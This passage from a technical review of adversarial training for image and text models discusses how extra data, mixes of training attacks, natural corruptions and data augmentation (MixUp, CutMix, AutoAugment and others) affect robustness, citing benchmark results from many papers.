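| PGD training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD training, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
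| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Unlabelled images raised both standard and robust accuracy when combined with adversarial training, but did not improve robustness without it. The gain of almost 13 points for PGD training probably overstates the benefit of the images, because Pang and colleagues used a better weight decay and reached 52.2% accuracy under a stricter attack without extra images. The TRADES comparison starts from a stronger baseline and still shows a gain of almost 8 points.

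Extra data also made it less important to stop training at the right time. When Carmon and colleagues trained on labelled images alone, robust accuracy declined late in training (robust overfitting), but it didn't when they added the 500,000 unlabelled images. Self-training improved clean accuracy about three times as much with small labelled sets as with large ones. Generated images can replace unlabelled ones, but they bring their own complications.

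For linear regression without noise, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that a version of robust self-training never has a higher standard error than standard training, and that its robust error equals its standard error. The proof assumes an unlimited supply of unlabelled inputs from the same source as the test data, so the guarantee doesn't cover a developer who collects images from elsewhere.

Self-training is less certain to undo the harm from directed attacks. Clarysse and colleagues suspect that it may not, because such attacks weaken every feature that matters, but they leave the experiment to others. Their linear model gives reason for more optimism. After standard training on 50 examples, the classifier in the first worked example makes practically no errors on unattacked inputs, so its labels for new inputs would be as good as real ones. With several thousand of these newly labeled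 inputs, no combination of the noise would separate the classes any more, and adversarial training would have to use the signal. The waterbird networks are a harder case because they could mislabel up to 10% of new inputs.

### When more data does not help

More data can make an adversarially trained model worse. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) proves for simple problems that the effect depends on the strength of the attack used in training. With a weak attack, test error falls as the data grows. With a medium attack, it can fall, rise and fall again. With a strong attack, it rises almost from the start.

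According to Raghunathan and colleagues, the strong attacks in this line of work are large enough to change the right answer. The training labels on attacked inputs are then wrong, and more data only reinforces the error. A developer can check for this by showing people some attacked training inputs and asking them for the right answer. If their answers differ from the labels, the remedy is a smaller attack budget. Medium-strength attacks are harder to handle in practice, because a developer who doubles the dataset and sees test error rise might give up just before more data would have helped.

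Two theoretical papers from 2026 add other exceptions. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* proves that adding more training examples whose signal is weaker than the attack raises clean accuracy on such examples but lowers robust accuracy. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* constructs a problem in which a small share of the training examples contains nothing the network can learn from. During adversarial training, the network memorises the noise in these examples and ends up with almost no robust error on the training data but a robust error of about 50% or more on new data. Removing or down-weighting bad examples could therefore help more than collecting additional data.

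Fitting every training example exactly can itself make a model less robust. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) reports a simulation that increased the number of training examples from 80 to 300. The error under attack rose from 1.23 to 2.25 for a method that passes through every data point, and fell from 0.19 to 0.12 for one that doesn't. More data may also fail to fully restore clean accuracy. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves for one family of models that, outside a special case, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data. This contradicts the hope that enough data always removes the loss, but not the CIFAR-10 measurements behind that hope.

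### Testing for a shortage of data

A developer can check for a data shortage by training both the untreated and the treated model on a quarter, a half and all of the data, and comparing their robust accuracy at each size. Each size needs several random subsets, and the settings need retuning at least for the smallest and the largest. If the treated model is less robust but the gap shrinks as the data grows, more data is likely to help, with or without labels. If the treated model is more robust at every size, harm from a data shortage is unlikely. If it is less robust and the gap widens as the data grows, the budget or the quality of the examples is a more likely cause than the amount of data.

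Raising the training budget in small steps from zero also helps. In the theorem and in the waterbird experiments with 20 images, robust error rose as soon as the budget did. A single run at the full budget can't show that pattern. A developer who sees a poor result from that run may try a stronger training attack, which made things worse on the small CIFAR-10 sample.

Small projects often lack test data as well. A developer needs roughly 850 test images to confirm a difference like the one between 33.5% and 29.1%, if the two models' errors are unrelated. With 50 test images, each figure has a margin of error of about 13 points. Directed attacks can partly ease this shortage, because a developer can often apply them to any labelled picture of the right kind, including pictures from public collections that differ too much from the project's own to be good training data.

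If more data isn't available, standard training, or adversarial training with a small budget, may be safer against a directed attack. Clarysse and colleagues also hypothesize that projects with little data should avoid training on attacks that remove much of the class information, whatever attack is expected in use. If they are right, the best attack to train on can differ from the one the model will face.

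## Choosing which attacks to train on

Adversarial training prepares a model for the attacks used in training, but a real attacker may change the input in some other way. Training against one kind of attack can give little protection against another, and occasionally it makes the model easier to fool. The developer therefore has to choose the training attacks together, not one at a time.

### Why two kinds of attack can conflict

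Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared attackers with different kinds of budget. One attacker has the usual per-pixel budget and may change every pixel slightly. Another may change a few pixels by a lot, as long as the changes add up to no more than a fixed total.

"Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations" proves that robustness to small changes in every feature can conflict with robustness to a large change in one feature. The proof uses a simple model with two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input has one strong feature, which equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise, and $d$ weak features, which are normally distributed with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1. With 10,000 weak features, $\eta = 0.02$ and $p_0 = 0.95$, a classifier that adds up the weak features gets a total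 with mean $200y$ and standard deviation 100, so the total has the correct sign 97.7% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.04 can move the total by 400, which reduces accuracy to 2.3%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy under this attack. But an attacker who can change the features by a combined total of 2 can flip the strong feature between $+1$ and $-1$, which reduces that classifier's accuracy to zero and barely affects the classifier that uses the weak features.

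No cleverer classifier escapes the conflict. Suppose the strong feature points to $+1$ and the weak features point to $-1$. The input could be a $+1$ example after the per-pixel attack or a $-1$ example after the total-budget attack, and the two cases look exactly alike. Any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other, so

$$\text{accuracy under per-pixel attack} + \text{accuracy under total-budget attack} \;\le\; 100\%$$

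A classifier that always gives the same answer does just as well, with 50% accuracy under each attack. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker result for per-pixel changes combined with small rotations and shifts. They warn against concluding from such a simple model that the conflict is unavoidable on real data.

### How large the conflict is in practice

On CIFAR-10 the conflict was much milder. The table gives accuracy with a per-pixel budget of 4 and a total budget of 2,000, both on the 0-to-255 scale. In the last column, the attacker uses whichever attack works on each image.

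| Attacks used in training | Clean | Per-pixel | Total-budget | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Per-pixel | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Total-budget | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, averaged | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, worst for each image | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The network without adversarial training scores zero under both attacks, so none of these training methods makes it less robust to either one. But under the total-budget attack, per-pixel training scores 50 points lower than total-budget training. A network trained on the worst of both attacks scores about four to five points lower under each attack than one trained only on that attack.

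Some of that loss of accuracy may be avoidable. The networks trained on both attacks fitted their training data perfectly and lost accuracy only on new images, so more data might help. Tramèr and Boneh also used a weight decay of 0.0002, which Pang and colleagues later found to be too low for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. On the other hand, the reported accuracies may be too high. According to *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), they might fall if the attacks restarted from several random points, although Tramèr and Boneh do describe 20 restarts for their gradient attacks on CIFAR-10.

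Results were worse on handwritten digits. A network trained on per-pixel attacks had 91.1% accuracy under those attacks but only 12.1% under total-budget attacks, about the same as the untreated network's 12.4%. A gradient attack alone would have hidden this, since it left accuracy at 66.9%. The network had learned to ignore any pixel value below 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, and 0.3 was the most that the training attacks could change a pixel. Most pixels in these images are black (0). An attacker with a total budget can raise some of them above 0.3, but the gradient is zero until they pass that threshold, so a gradient attack can't identify which pixels to change. Attacks that don't use gradients found them. Networks trained on several attacks at once also learned to ignore low pixel values, and the best of them kept only 52.4% accuracy when the attacker could choose among three kinds of budget.

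An attacker can also combine two kinds of change, dividing the total allowed amount between them. A CIFAR-10 network trained on both per-pixel changes and small rotations had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to pick one, but 56.0% when it could combine them.

### Budgets large enough to change the right answer

Training with a larger perturbation budget protects against larger changes, but some of those changes may alter what the image shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. People call the new image a 5, but a model trained to ignore changes of that size still classifies it as a 3. This failure is called excessive invariance. The usual test of robust accuracy can't detect it because the image keeps its original label, 3, so the model's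 answer counts as correct.

Tramèr and colleagues produced such images automatically by taking a digit, finding the most similar training image of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, and making the first look more like the second within the budget. They also edited some images by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and the researchers compared the models' answers with these new labels. With a per-pixel budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the images whose label had changed, and a network trained with PGD at that budget agreed on none. Every robust model they tested did worse than the undefended network. Robust training was therefore harmful here, but the sample is small, since the automatic method changed people's answers on only 21 of 100 images at this budget.

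Even a network with a mathematical guarantee of robustness can disagree with people about altered images. One network was proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test set for any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, but it agreed with people on about 60% of the automatically altered images and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof is correct, but it defines accuracy by the images' original labels, even when people would label the altered images differently.

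A model can become this insensitive without losing clean accuracy because the dataset is so tidy. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in this dataset, although it should be of little use for handwriting in general. Nearly every pixel is either 0 or 1, so changing one by 0.4 can't move it across the midpoint, and the count stays the same. Training therefore favours this feature even though it doesn't define the digit.

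Reducing the budget to 0.2 helped only partly, and the trained networks were still worse than the undefended one on these images. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack improved agreement with people, but networks trained with large budgets remained worse than the undefended one. This evidence comes only from digits, where models can withstand unusually large changes. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25 on the 0-to-255 scale reliably fooled people. The usual budget of 8 is therefore probably much safer than the 32 that some defences aim for.

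### Fog, noise and other natural corruptions

Adversarial training also affects how a model handles unintentional image corruption. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested CIFAR-10 networks on a benchmark of 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity. Adversarial training improved the average result, with gains on noise and blur. But at the most severe level of contrast loss, the adversarially trained network had 55.3% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for the network without adversarial training. It also did much worse on fog.

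Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trace the difference to spatial frequency. Noise and many kinds of blur mainly affect high frequencies, which carry fine detail, while fog and low contrast mainly affect low frequencies, the gradual changes in brightness across an image. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on gradual changes, so its accuracy drops when those changes are distorted. Yin and colleagues tested this by adding noise of a fixed total size at chosen frequencies. At the very lowest frequencies, the normally trained network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one, but at high frequencies the adversarially trained network did far better.

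Frequency is only part of the explanation. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same frequencies as fog, and its accuracy in the heaviest fog was lower (46.3%) than without that training (74.3%).

Researchers disagree about how adversarial training affects overall robustness to image corruptions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ordinary adversarial training can greatly reduce it, especially for fog and low contrast. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports that ordinary adversarial training can do as well as AdvProp, a more elaborate method that processes clean and attacked images through separate normalisation layers. The findings on fog are more consistent. In *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors* (2023),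 a variant of adversarial training made a detector for driving scenes about 5% better on corrupted images in general but worse in snow and fog. A developer of a driving system would want to see the snow and fog results separately, since the average hides the decline.

### Uneven effects across classes

In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025), adversarial training on ImageNet raised a network's average error on corrupted images from 58.1% to 71.4%. Its error on clean images also rose, by 11 points, so most of the increase may reflect lower accuracy overall rather than a particular weakness to corruption.

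Adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean images more for some classes than for others, and the standard deviation of the error across classes rose from 15.7 to 17.8 points. Under a PGD attack, the standard deviation rose much more, from 4.7 to 15.8 points, but that increase is less worrying than it looks. Without adversarial training, the network misclassified 94% of attacked images, so nearly all classes were close to 100% error and could hardly differ. Adversarial training reduced the average error to 70%, and some classes improved more than others.

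Amerehi and Healy propose giving the network labels that identify which alteration was applied to each image. This reduced the standard deviation on clean images to 16.8 points and error under PGD to 32.7%. The PGD error is only six points above the clean error, an unusually small gap, and they tested no other attack. The model should be checked for gradient masking before anyone relies on this result.

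### Word swaps and inserted text

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) looks for similar conflicts in language models that score texts. It covers retrievers, which search a collection for passages relevant to a query; rerankers, which sort those passages; and reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other language models on the scores. Scores make it easy to tell whether an attack has worked. For example, an attack on a reranker succeeds if an irrelevant passage reaches first place.

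Each kind of model was trained at several strengths to see whether stronger training made it more robust. Stronger training on spelling and word edits, or on gradient-guided word swaps, reliably helped against edits and swaps, but its correlation with robustness to inserted text was weak, mixed or adverse. In rerankers, sentence-insertion attacks tended to succeed more often with stronger training on edits (a correlation of 0.32) and less often with stronger training on inserted text ($-0.76$).

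The table shows rerankers trained at medium strength. The first two columns of results give the average number of steps an attack needed, counting failed attacks as 512 steps, so higher is better. The last column gives the share of inserted sentences that raised a passage's score, so lower is better.

| Attacks used in training | Spelling and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Inserted sentences |
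|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 62 | 21.1% |
| Spelling and word edits | 270 | 106 | 23.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 202 | 178 | 21.8% |
| PGD on word representations | 168 | 76 | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | 112 | 52 | 0.2% |
| All four | 273 | 151 | 0.3% |

Training on inserted text nearly eliminated the insertion problem but made the reranker slightly easier to attack with edits and swaps. By contrast, the same training made reward models harder to attack with swaps, which then took 142 steps instead of 94. Combining all four kinds of training gave the reranker good results on every measure, and its score on ordinary ranking tasks rose slightly, from 61.5 to 62.4. But attackers given 512 steps still succeeded 81% of the time with edits and 94% with gradient-guided swaps.

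Training a language model also tests the reward model, and less artificially than the other attacks, because it reinforces answers that score highly, including bad answers that the reward model overrates. When Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward model that had received the combined training, an AI judge preferred its answers to those of a model trained with the untreated reward model, by 46% to 43% at one setting and 46% to 40% at another.

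Not every experiment finds a conflict. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) adversarially trained five models that classify the sentiment of Arabic tweets. The attacks ranged from added vowel marks to paraphrases, and every model became more robust to all six, with gains of 0.8 to 48 points. A model can therefore improve on several attacks at once, but testing whether its robustness carries over to other attacks requires some that were left out of training.

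### Adding attacks one at a time

Developers often learn about a new attack after they have trained a model, and training again from scratch takes a lot of computation. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, studied fine-tuning the existing model instead. They started with a CIFAR-10 network trained against changes of limited overall size. Fine-tuning it on StAdv, an attack that slightly bends the image, lowered its accuracy under the original attack from 69.7% to 45.5%. When they next fine-tuned it on per-pixel changes, its accuracy under StAdv fell from 54.5% to 11.2%.

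To reduce this forgetting, they added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\,\max_{x'\in C(x_i)} \lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

Here $h$ gives the logits, $C(x_i)$ is the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make, $m$ is the number of training images and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large when an attack can move the logits far from their values on the clean image. Dai and colleagues prove that the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the logits. A small gap doesn't guarantee good robustness, because a model that always gives the same answer has no gap. The measured accuracies therefore matter more than the theorem. With the penalty in both initial training and fine-tuning, the two drops shrank from 24 to 8 points and from 43 to 14.

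They also tried a penalty that needs less compute because it replaces the attack with random noise. In initial training, it improved robustness to attacks the model had not seen. For fine-tuning, they tested 144 pairs of old and new attacks on a small subset of ImageNet and measured accuracy when the attacker could choose either attack. The noise penalty lowered this accuracy for many pairs. The adversarial penalty usually raised it, by up to about 7 points according to their summary and by 8.7 for one pair. All these models had adversarial training, so the result is evidence that some forms of it work less well than others, not that it makes models less robust than they would be without it.

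### What speaks for each choice

Dai and colleagues also compared several ways of training on the same four attacks on CIFAR-10: the three above and one that shifts colours. "Any of the four" means the attacker picks the most damaging attack for each image. The hours for the one-at-a-time methods are the total for the initial training and all three updates.

| Training | Clean | Average of the four | Any of the four | Hours |
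|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four at once, worst for each image | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61 |
| All four at once, averaged | 87.8% | 54.5% | 30.4% | 52 |
| All four at once, one at random per batch | 86.3% | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13 |
| One at a time, newest only | 90.4% | 42.3% | 2.5% | 16 |
| One at a time, worst of those known | 83.6% | 57.7% | 36.0% | 27 |
| One at a time, sampled, with the adversarial penalty | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 27 |

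- Training on one attack is reasonable if the attacker really can make only one kind of change. It usually gives the best accuracy under that attack, although with very little data a directed attack can be a bad choice even when the model will face it.
- Training on the worst of several attacks suits a model whose attacker can choose. It gave the best protection in that case, but the program has to run every attack on every image, so the cost grows with each attack added.
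- Picking one attack at random for each batch takes about a fifth of the time and gives up about seven points against an attacker who can choose. Averaging over all the attacks did no better here and cost four times as much.
- Adding attacks one at a time suits a model already in use, provided that the older attacks stay in the mix. Fine-tuning on the newest attack alone left almost no protection against an attacker with a choice.

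The table only weakly supports using the adversarial penalty for the last option. Without the penalty, fine-tuning on the worst of the known attacks took the same total time and did one point better against an attacker who can choose among them. The penalty did improve clean accuracy, speed up updates and protect against attacks not yet known. After initial training on the first attack alone, accuracy against any of the four attacks was 31.3% with the penalty and 1.2% without it. On two other datasets, training from scratch did better than adding attacks one at a time.

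### A matrix of training attacks and test attacks

A developer can find a bad trade by putting the results in a table like the CIFAR-10 and reranker ones, with one row for each choice of training attacks and one column for each test. The first row has to show an untreated model, so that the developer can tell harm from shortfall for each attack. A different mix of attacks or better settings might reduce a shortfall.

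The columns should include:

- every attack used in training, and at least one that no model trained on
- an attack that doesn't use gradients, for each kind of budget
- an attacker who can choose among the attacks, and one who can combine them
- the natural corruptions expected in use, listed separately
- images altered so that the right answer changes, with labels from people
- clean accuracy, and the accuracy of the worst few classes

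For language models, different families of jailbreak can take the place of the different budgets.

The full matrix can take a lot of compute, so it makes sense to start with the untreated row and the one or two most promising candidates. Some apparent losses in a 50-cell matrix will be due to chance, so the developer should repeat both training runs before dropping an attack because of one bad cell.

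## Choosing data augmentation

After choosing the training attacks, a developer still has to choose the ordinary alterations that go with them. Some developers use alterations alone, without any attacks. For images, the main options are:

- Flips and crops mirror the picture or shift it by a few pixels. Researchers group them with slight rotations and colour changes as classical augmentation.
- CutOut blanks out a square of the picture.
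- MixUp blends two pictures and their labels, for example 70% cat and 30% dog. Manifold MixUp blends the network's internal representations of the pictures instead.
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and divides the label by area.
- Generated images come from a second model that has learned to produce new examples.

The developer also sets the probability that the program alters each training image. MixUp and CutMix have made networks easier to fool when used without adversarial training, but CutMix is one of the more useful options when combined with it. Results from one setting are therefore a poor guide to the other.

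### Augmentation without adversarial training

Several papers had credited MixUp and CutMix with improving robustness. Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, noticed that these papers had always added classical augmentation too and tried only one probability or one fixed schedule. They therefore tested MixUp, Manifold MixUp, CutMix, CutOut and generated images separately, each with and without classical augmentation, at ten probabilities from 10% to 100%. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and averaged three runs for each setting. They had generated images only for CIFAR-10.

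The table gives their overall ratings, all relative to a network with no augmentation.

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy, alone | Robustness, alone | Robustness, with classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | much higher | much higher | – |
| MixUp | slightly lower | much lower | slightly higher |
| Manifold MixUp | much higher | much lower | slightly higher |
| CutMix | much higher | much lower | slightly higher |
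| CutOut | slightly higher | slightly lower | much higher |
| Generated images | much lower | about the same | slightly higher |

MixUp, Manifold MixUp and CutMix reduced robustness when used alone, and reduced it further as the probability of applying them rose. Two of the three also raised clean accuracy considerably, so a developer who looked only at clean accuracy would have chosen them. Generated images replaced real ones in this experiment, so the network saw no real photographs at a probability of 100%, which may explain the loss of clean accuracy.

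Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found that classical augmentation alone made the network much more robust. When they added MixUp, Manifold MixUp, CutMix or generated images, the improvement was only slight, and only CutOut kept the full benefit. They conclude that the newer methods improve robustness only in combination with classical augmentation, but by their ratings, those four additions seem to have made the network less robust than classical augmentation alone did. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the combined runs always used classical augmentation with a probability of 50%. However, changing that probability had only a small effect when they used classical augmentation alone.

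### Two possible explanations for the harm

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues measured two things that might explain the harm. The first is the roughness of the decision function, which is how often a network changes its answer near a test image. For each of $s$ test images $x_i$, they drew $n$ random points $y_{ij}$ at a fixed distance from the image and counted the points where the network $f$ gave a different answer:

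$$\hat r = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)\neq f(y_{ij})\big]$$

With 1,000 images and 10 points around each, 50 changed answers would give a roughness of 0.005. They sampled only points at the full distance because almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is near its surface. In 3,072 dimensions, one for each number in a CIFAR image, about 95% of the volume lies in the outermost 0.1% of the radius.

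Networks with rougher decision functions were also easier to attack. Applying MixUp more often increased roughness, while applying classical augmentation more often hardly did. But random points rarely lie in the direction an attacker would choose. On CIFAR-10, they changed the network's answer roughly 0.3% to 1% of the time, whereas PGD fooled the networks on more than half of the images. Roughness is therefore a warning sign, but it can't replace testing with an attack. The correlation also doesn't show that roughness causes the vulnerability.

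The second measure is closeness to non-robust features, which are patterns that help a network predict the label but mean nothing to people. Attackers can exploit such patterns because small changes to the image can alter them. The researchers took 10,000 augmented images, 10,000 images built around non-robust features and 10,000 built around robust ones. They used a pretrained network to reduce each image to 100 numbers, and then found the nearest neighbour of every augmented image. That neighbour came from the non-robust set for 54% of CutMix images, 53% of MixUp images, 39% of generated images, 28% of CutOut images and 13% of images with classical augmentation. (Manifold MixUp has no figure, since it blends representations inside the network and produces no image to compare.)

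These figures fit the broad pattern but not the details. Generated images were closer to the non-robust set than CutOut images were, yet they reduced robustness less. MixUp combined with classical augmentation was further from that set than classical augmentation alone, at 9%, but gave a less robust network. CutMix images were also the closest to the robust set, at 30%. This may be partly because CutMix images differ so much from one another that their nearest neighbours usually come from some other set. The measure would then partly reflect variety, which isn't a fault.

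### A case where flips do harm too

Whether to start with classical augmentation depends on the kind of image. *AGVBench* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 augmentation and label-softening methods for recognising people by the veins in their hands. The table shows some of the results for ResNet-18 on TJU600, a set of palm images from 300 people. The attack was ten-step PGD.

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
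|---|---|---|
| None | 85.55% | 30.45% |
| Flips | 79.50% | 9.85% |
| CutOut | 87.38% | 16.05% |
| MixUp | 93.90% | 4.87% |
| CutMix | 92.97% | 28.13% |
| Random noise | 85.17% | 49.55% |
| Label smoothing | 94.88% | 70.37% |

MixUp raised clean accuracy by eight points but cut accuracy under attack by more than 25 points. Flipping the images lowered both. Li and colleagues suggest that geometric changes disturb the layout of the palm veins, which identifies the person. A flipped palm image may therefore not match its owner, a problem that doesn't arise when the task is to recognize a cat.

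MixUp lowered accuracy under PGD on three of the seven networks tested. On the other four, accuracy without augmentation was already below 7%, and MixUp left it about the same or raised it, for example from 0.48% to 5.23% on a small vision transformer.

Li and colleagues attribute the harm to MixUp's blended labels, which they think blur the boundaries between classes. But label smoothing also softens the labels, and it had the highest accuracy under PGD in the comparison. Either their explanation is incomplete or some of label smoothing's apparent robustness is false, which is possible because label smoothing can mask gradients.

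### What the small budgets leave uncertain

Both groups used very small perturbation budgets. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues based their main results on a per-pixel budget of 1 out of 255, rather than the usual 8, because larger budgets made the networks hard to tell apart. At a budget of 4, every CIFAR-10 network had a robust error of about 98% or more. The vein benchmark used a budget of 0.2, which is too small a change for an ordinary 8-bit image to record, so an attacker who had to submit an image file couldn't use this attack.

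None of these augmentations alone defends against an attack of the usual size, so the harm is a difference in robustness between networks that such an attack would defeat anyway. That difference matters to a developer who expects only tiny changes to the input, or who hopes to get some robustness without adversarial training.

Neither group used AutoAttack or an adaptive attack. If the vein network without augmentation was extremely overconfident, PGD may have missed successful attacks on it, and a stricter test could bring its 30.45% closer to MixUp's 4.87%. Li and colleagues' results for random noise and label smoothing need a stricter test even more, because gradient masking tends to produce false gains of this kind.

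### Why augmentation first seemed useless in adversarial training

Early studies of data augmentation in adversarial training found little benefit, but no harm. In 2020, Rice and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues both reported that nothing beyond random crops improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) explained why and showed how to make other augmentations help.

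In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test data starts to fall quickly soon after the learning rate drops late in training. The usual remedy is to keep the checkpoint from before the fall. MixUp and CutMix also prevent much of the fall, but they don't raise peak robust accuracy, so they don't help a developer who already keeps the best checkpoint.

Rebuffi and colleagues added weight averaging. Alongside the weights $\theta$ that training adjusts, the program keeps a running average $\theta'$ and updates it after every step:

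$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

They set $\tau$ to 0.999, so the influence of any one step falls to about 37% of its initial value after 1,000 further steps, or roughly ten epochs in their setup. They then tested the network with the averaged weights. Averaging works best when the versions it combines are equally good but make different mistakes. With ordinary crops, each version late in training is worse than the one before and the average declines too, whereas CutMix keeps the versions about equally robust and the average keeps improving.

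They trained a large network, WRN-28-10, with TRADES and tested it with a combination of attacks based on AutoAttack, at a budget of 8. With weight averaging, CutMix raised robust accuracy by 3.06 points over ordinary crops, and MixUp raised it by 0.91 points. Without averaging, the best MixUp model was clearly worse than the best model with ordinary crops, so a developer who tested MixUp before adding averaging would have dropped it. The group's best model reached 60.07%, almost three points above the previous record without extra data.

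MixUp may have done worse because it is hard to choose how strongly to blend the images. In a separate comparison, weak blending gave 55.6% robust accuracy and strong blending gave 53.8%, about the same as no blending (53.7%). Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that strong blends look too unlike real images, while very weak ones add too little. They trained only two models per setting, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance.

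### Hardness and diversity

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, showed that augmentation can help even without weight averaging if it has the right strength and enough variety. They call the strength "hardness" and measure it with a network that has had adversarial training but no augmentation:

$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy on the original test images}}{\text{robust accuracy on the augmented test images}}$$

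The reference network had 46.9% robust accuracy on the original images. An augmentation that lowers its robust accuracy to 30% has a hardness of 1.56. By this measure, rotating the image by 15 degrees is about as hard as blanking out an 11-by-11-pixel square.

They trained a small network, WRN-34-1, with 12 kinds of alteration at up to seven levels of hardness. For some alterations, the first small increase in hardness raised both clean and robust accuracy. Further increases usually lowered clean accuracy while robust accuracy kept rising, because the network overfitted less. Beyond a certain point both fell, because the network was too small to fit such difficult images under attack. Robust overfitting kept shrinking even then, so less overfitting isn't enough to show that an augmentation is working. Hardness also didn't affect accuracy in this way for every alteration. Shifting the image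 further, for example, made no consistent difference, possibly because most CIFAR-10 objects are in the middle and a shift mainly removes background.

Increasing diversity had fewer drawbacks. Li and Spratling did this in three ways while keeping the average hardness about the same. They chose among up to ten kinds of alteration, varied where they applied CutOut or a crop, and varied the strength from image to image. Using more kinds and more places improved both clean and robust accuracy. Varying the strength raised clean accuracy for almost every alteration but robust accuracy for only some.

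They then used AutoAttack to compare complete augmentation schemes. AutoAugment and TrivialAugment both combine many changes of colour and shape, which AutoAugment chooses using a policy found by search and TrivialAugment chooses at random. Every row also includes flips and crops, and the figures are averages over three runs without weight averaging.

| Augmentation | WRN-34-1 (small) | PreActResNet-18 (larger) |
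|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 45.11% | 48.21% |
| CutOut | 45.22% | 49.18% |
| CutMix | 45.10% | 49.73% |
| AutoAugment | 42.62% | 49.15% |
| TrivialAugment | 42.06% | 48.83% |
| Li and Spratling's scheme | 46.15% | 50.74% |

AutoAugment and TrivialAugment lowered the small network's robust accuracy by about three points compared with flips and crops alone. The same settings helped the larger network slightly. Part of AutoAugment's drop came from selecting the wrong checkpoint, because the selection relied on PGD. The final checkpoint scored 43.28%, still almost two points below flips and crops.

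PGD was also misleading about AutoAugment. Earlier researchers had reported that AutoAugment greatly improved robustness in adversarial training. Li and Spratling reproduced the gain under PGD, but under AutoAttack most of it disappeared on the larger network, and AutoAugment reduced robustness on the small one.

The harm may come from a lack of tuning. Li and Spratling tuned CutOut for each network but didn't have the computing power to tune the strength of AutoAugment. The best CutOut square was 8 by 8 pixels on the small network and 20 by 20 on the larger one, which is more than six times the area. A weaker AutoAugment might not have harmed the small network.

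Their own scheme applies flips, a more varied crop, one change of colour or shape, and random erasing, in that order. This crop cuts out a region of random size and moves it to a random place. Replacing it with the ordinary crop lowered robust accuracy from 50.74% to 50.15%, so most of the gain must come from the rest of the scheme. On the much wider WRN-34-10 network, the scheme raised robust accuracy from 53.42% to 55.83%, and a gentler version with weight averaging reached 57.70%. This suggests that averaging adds to the benefit of augmentation but isn't required for it.

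### Augment first, then attack

The program should augment each image before attacking it. Mądry and colleagues used this order for flips and crops, and MixUp, which blends two images, illustrates why it matters. Suppose the program attacks two images, changing each pixel by at most 8, and then blends them equally. If the attack raised a pixel by 8 in one image and lowered it by 8 in the other, the changes cancel out, and if it changed the pixel by 8 in only one image, a change of 4 remains. The remaining changes were also chosen for the original images rather than the blend, so the network trains on a weaker attack than the developer intended.

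Other alterations cause similar problems when the program applies them after the attack. CutOut erases the part of the attack that falls in the pixels it covers, and CutMix combines pieces of two attacks designed for different pictures. If the program alters the image first and then attacks it, the attack can use its full budget on the picture the network receives. The budget must then be measured from the altered image, because even a one-pixel shift can change some pixel values by far more than 8.

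### Generated images

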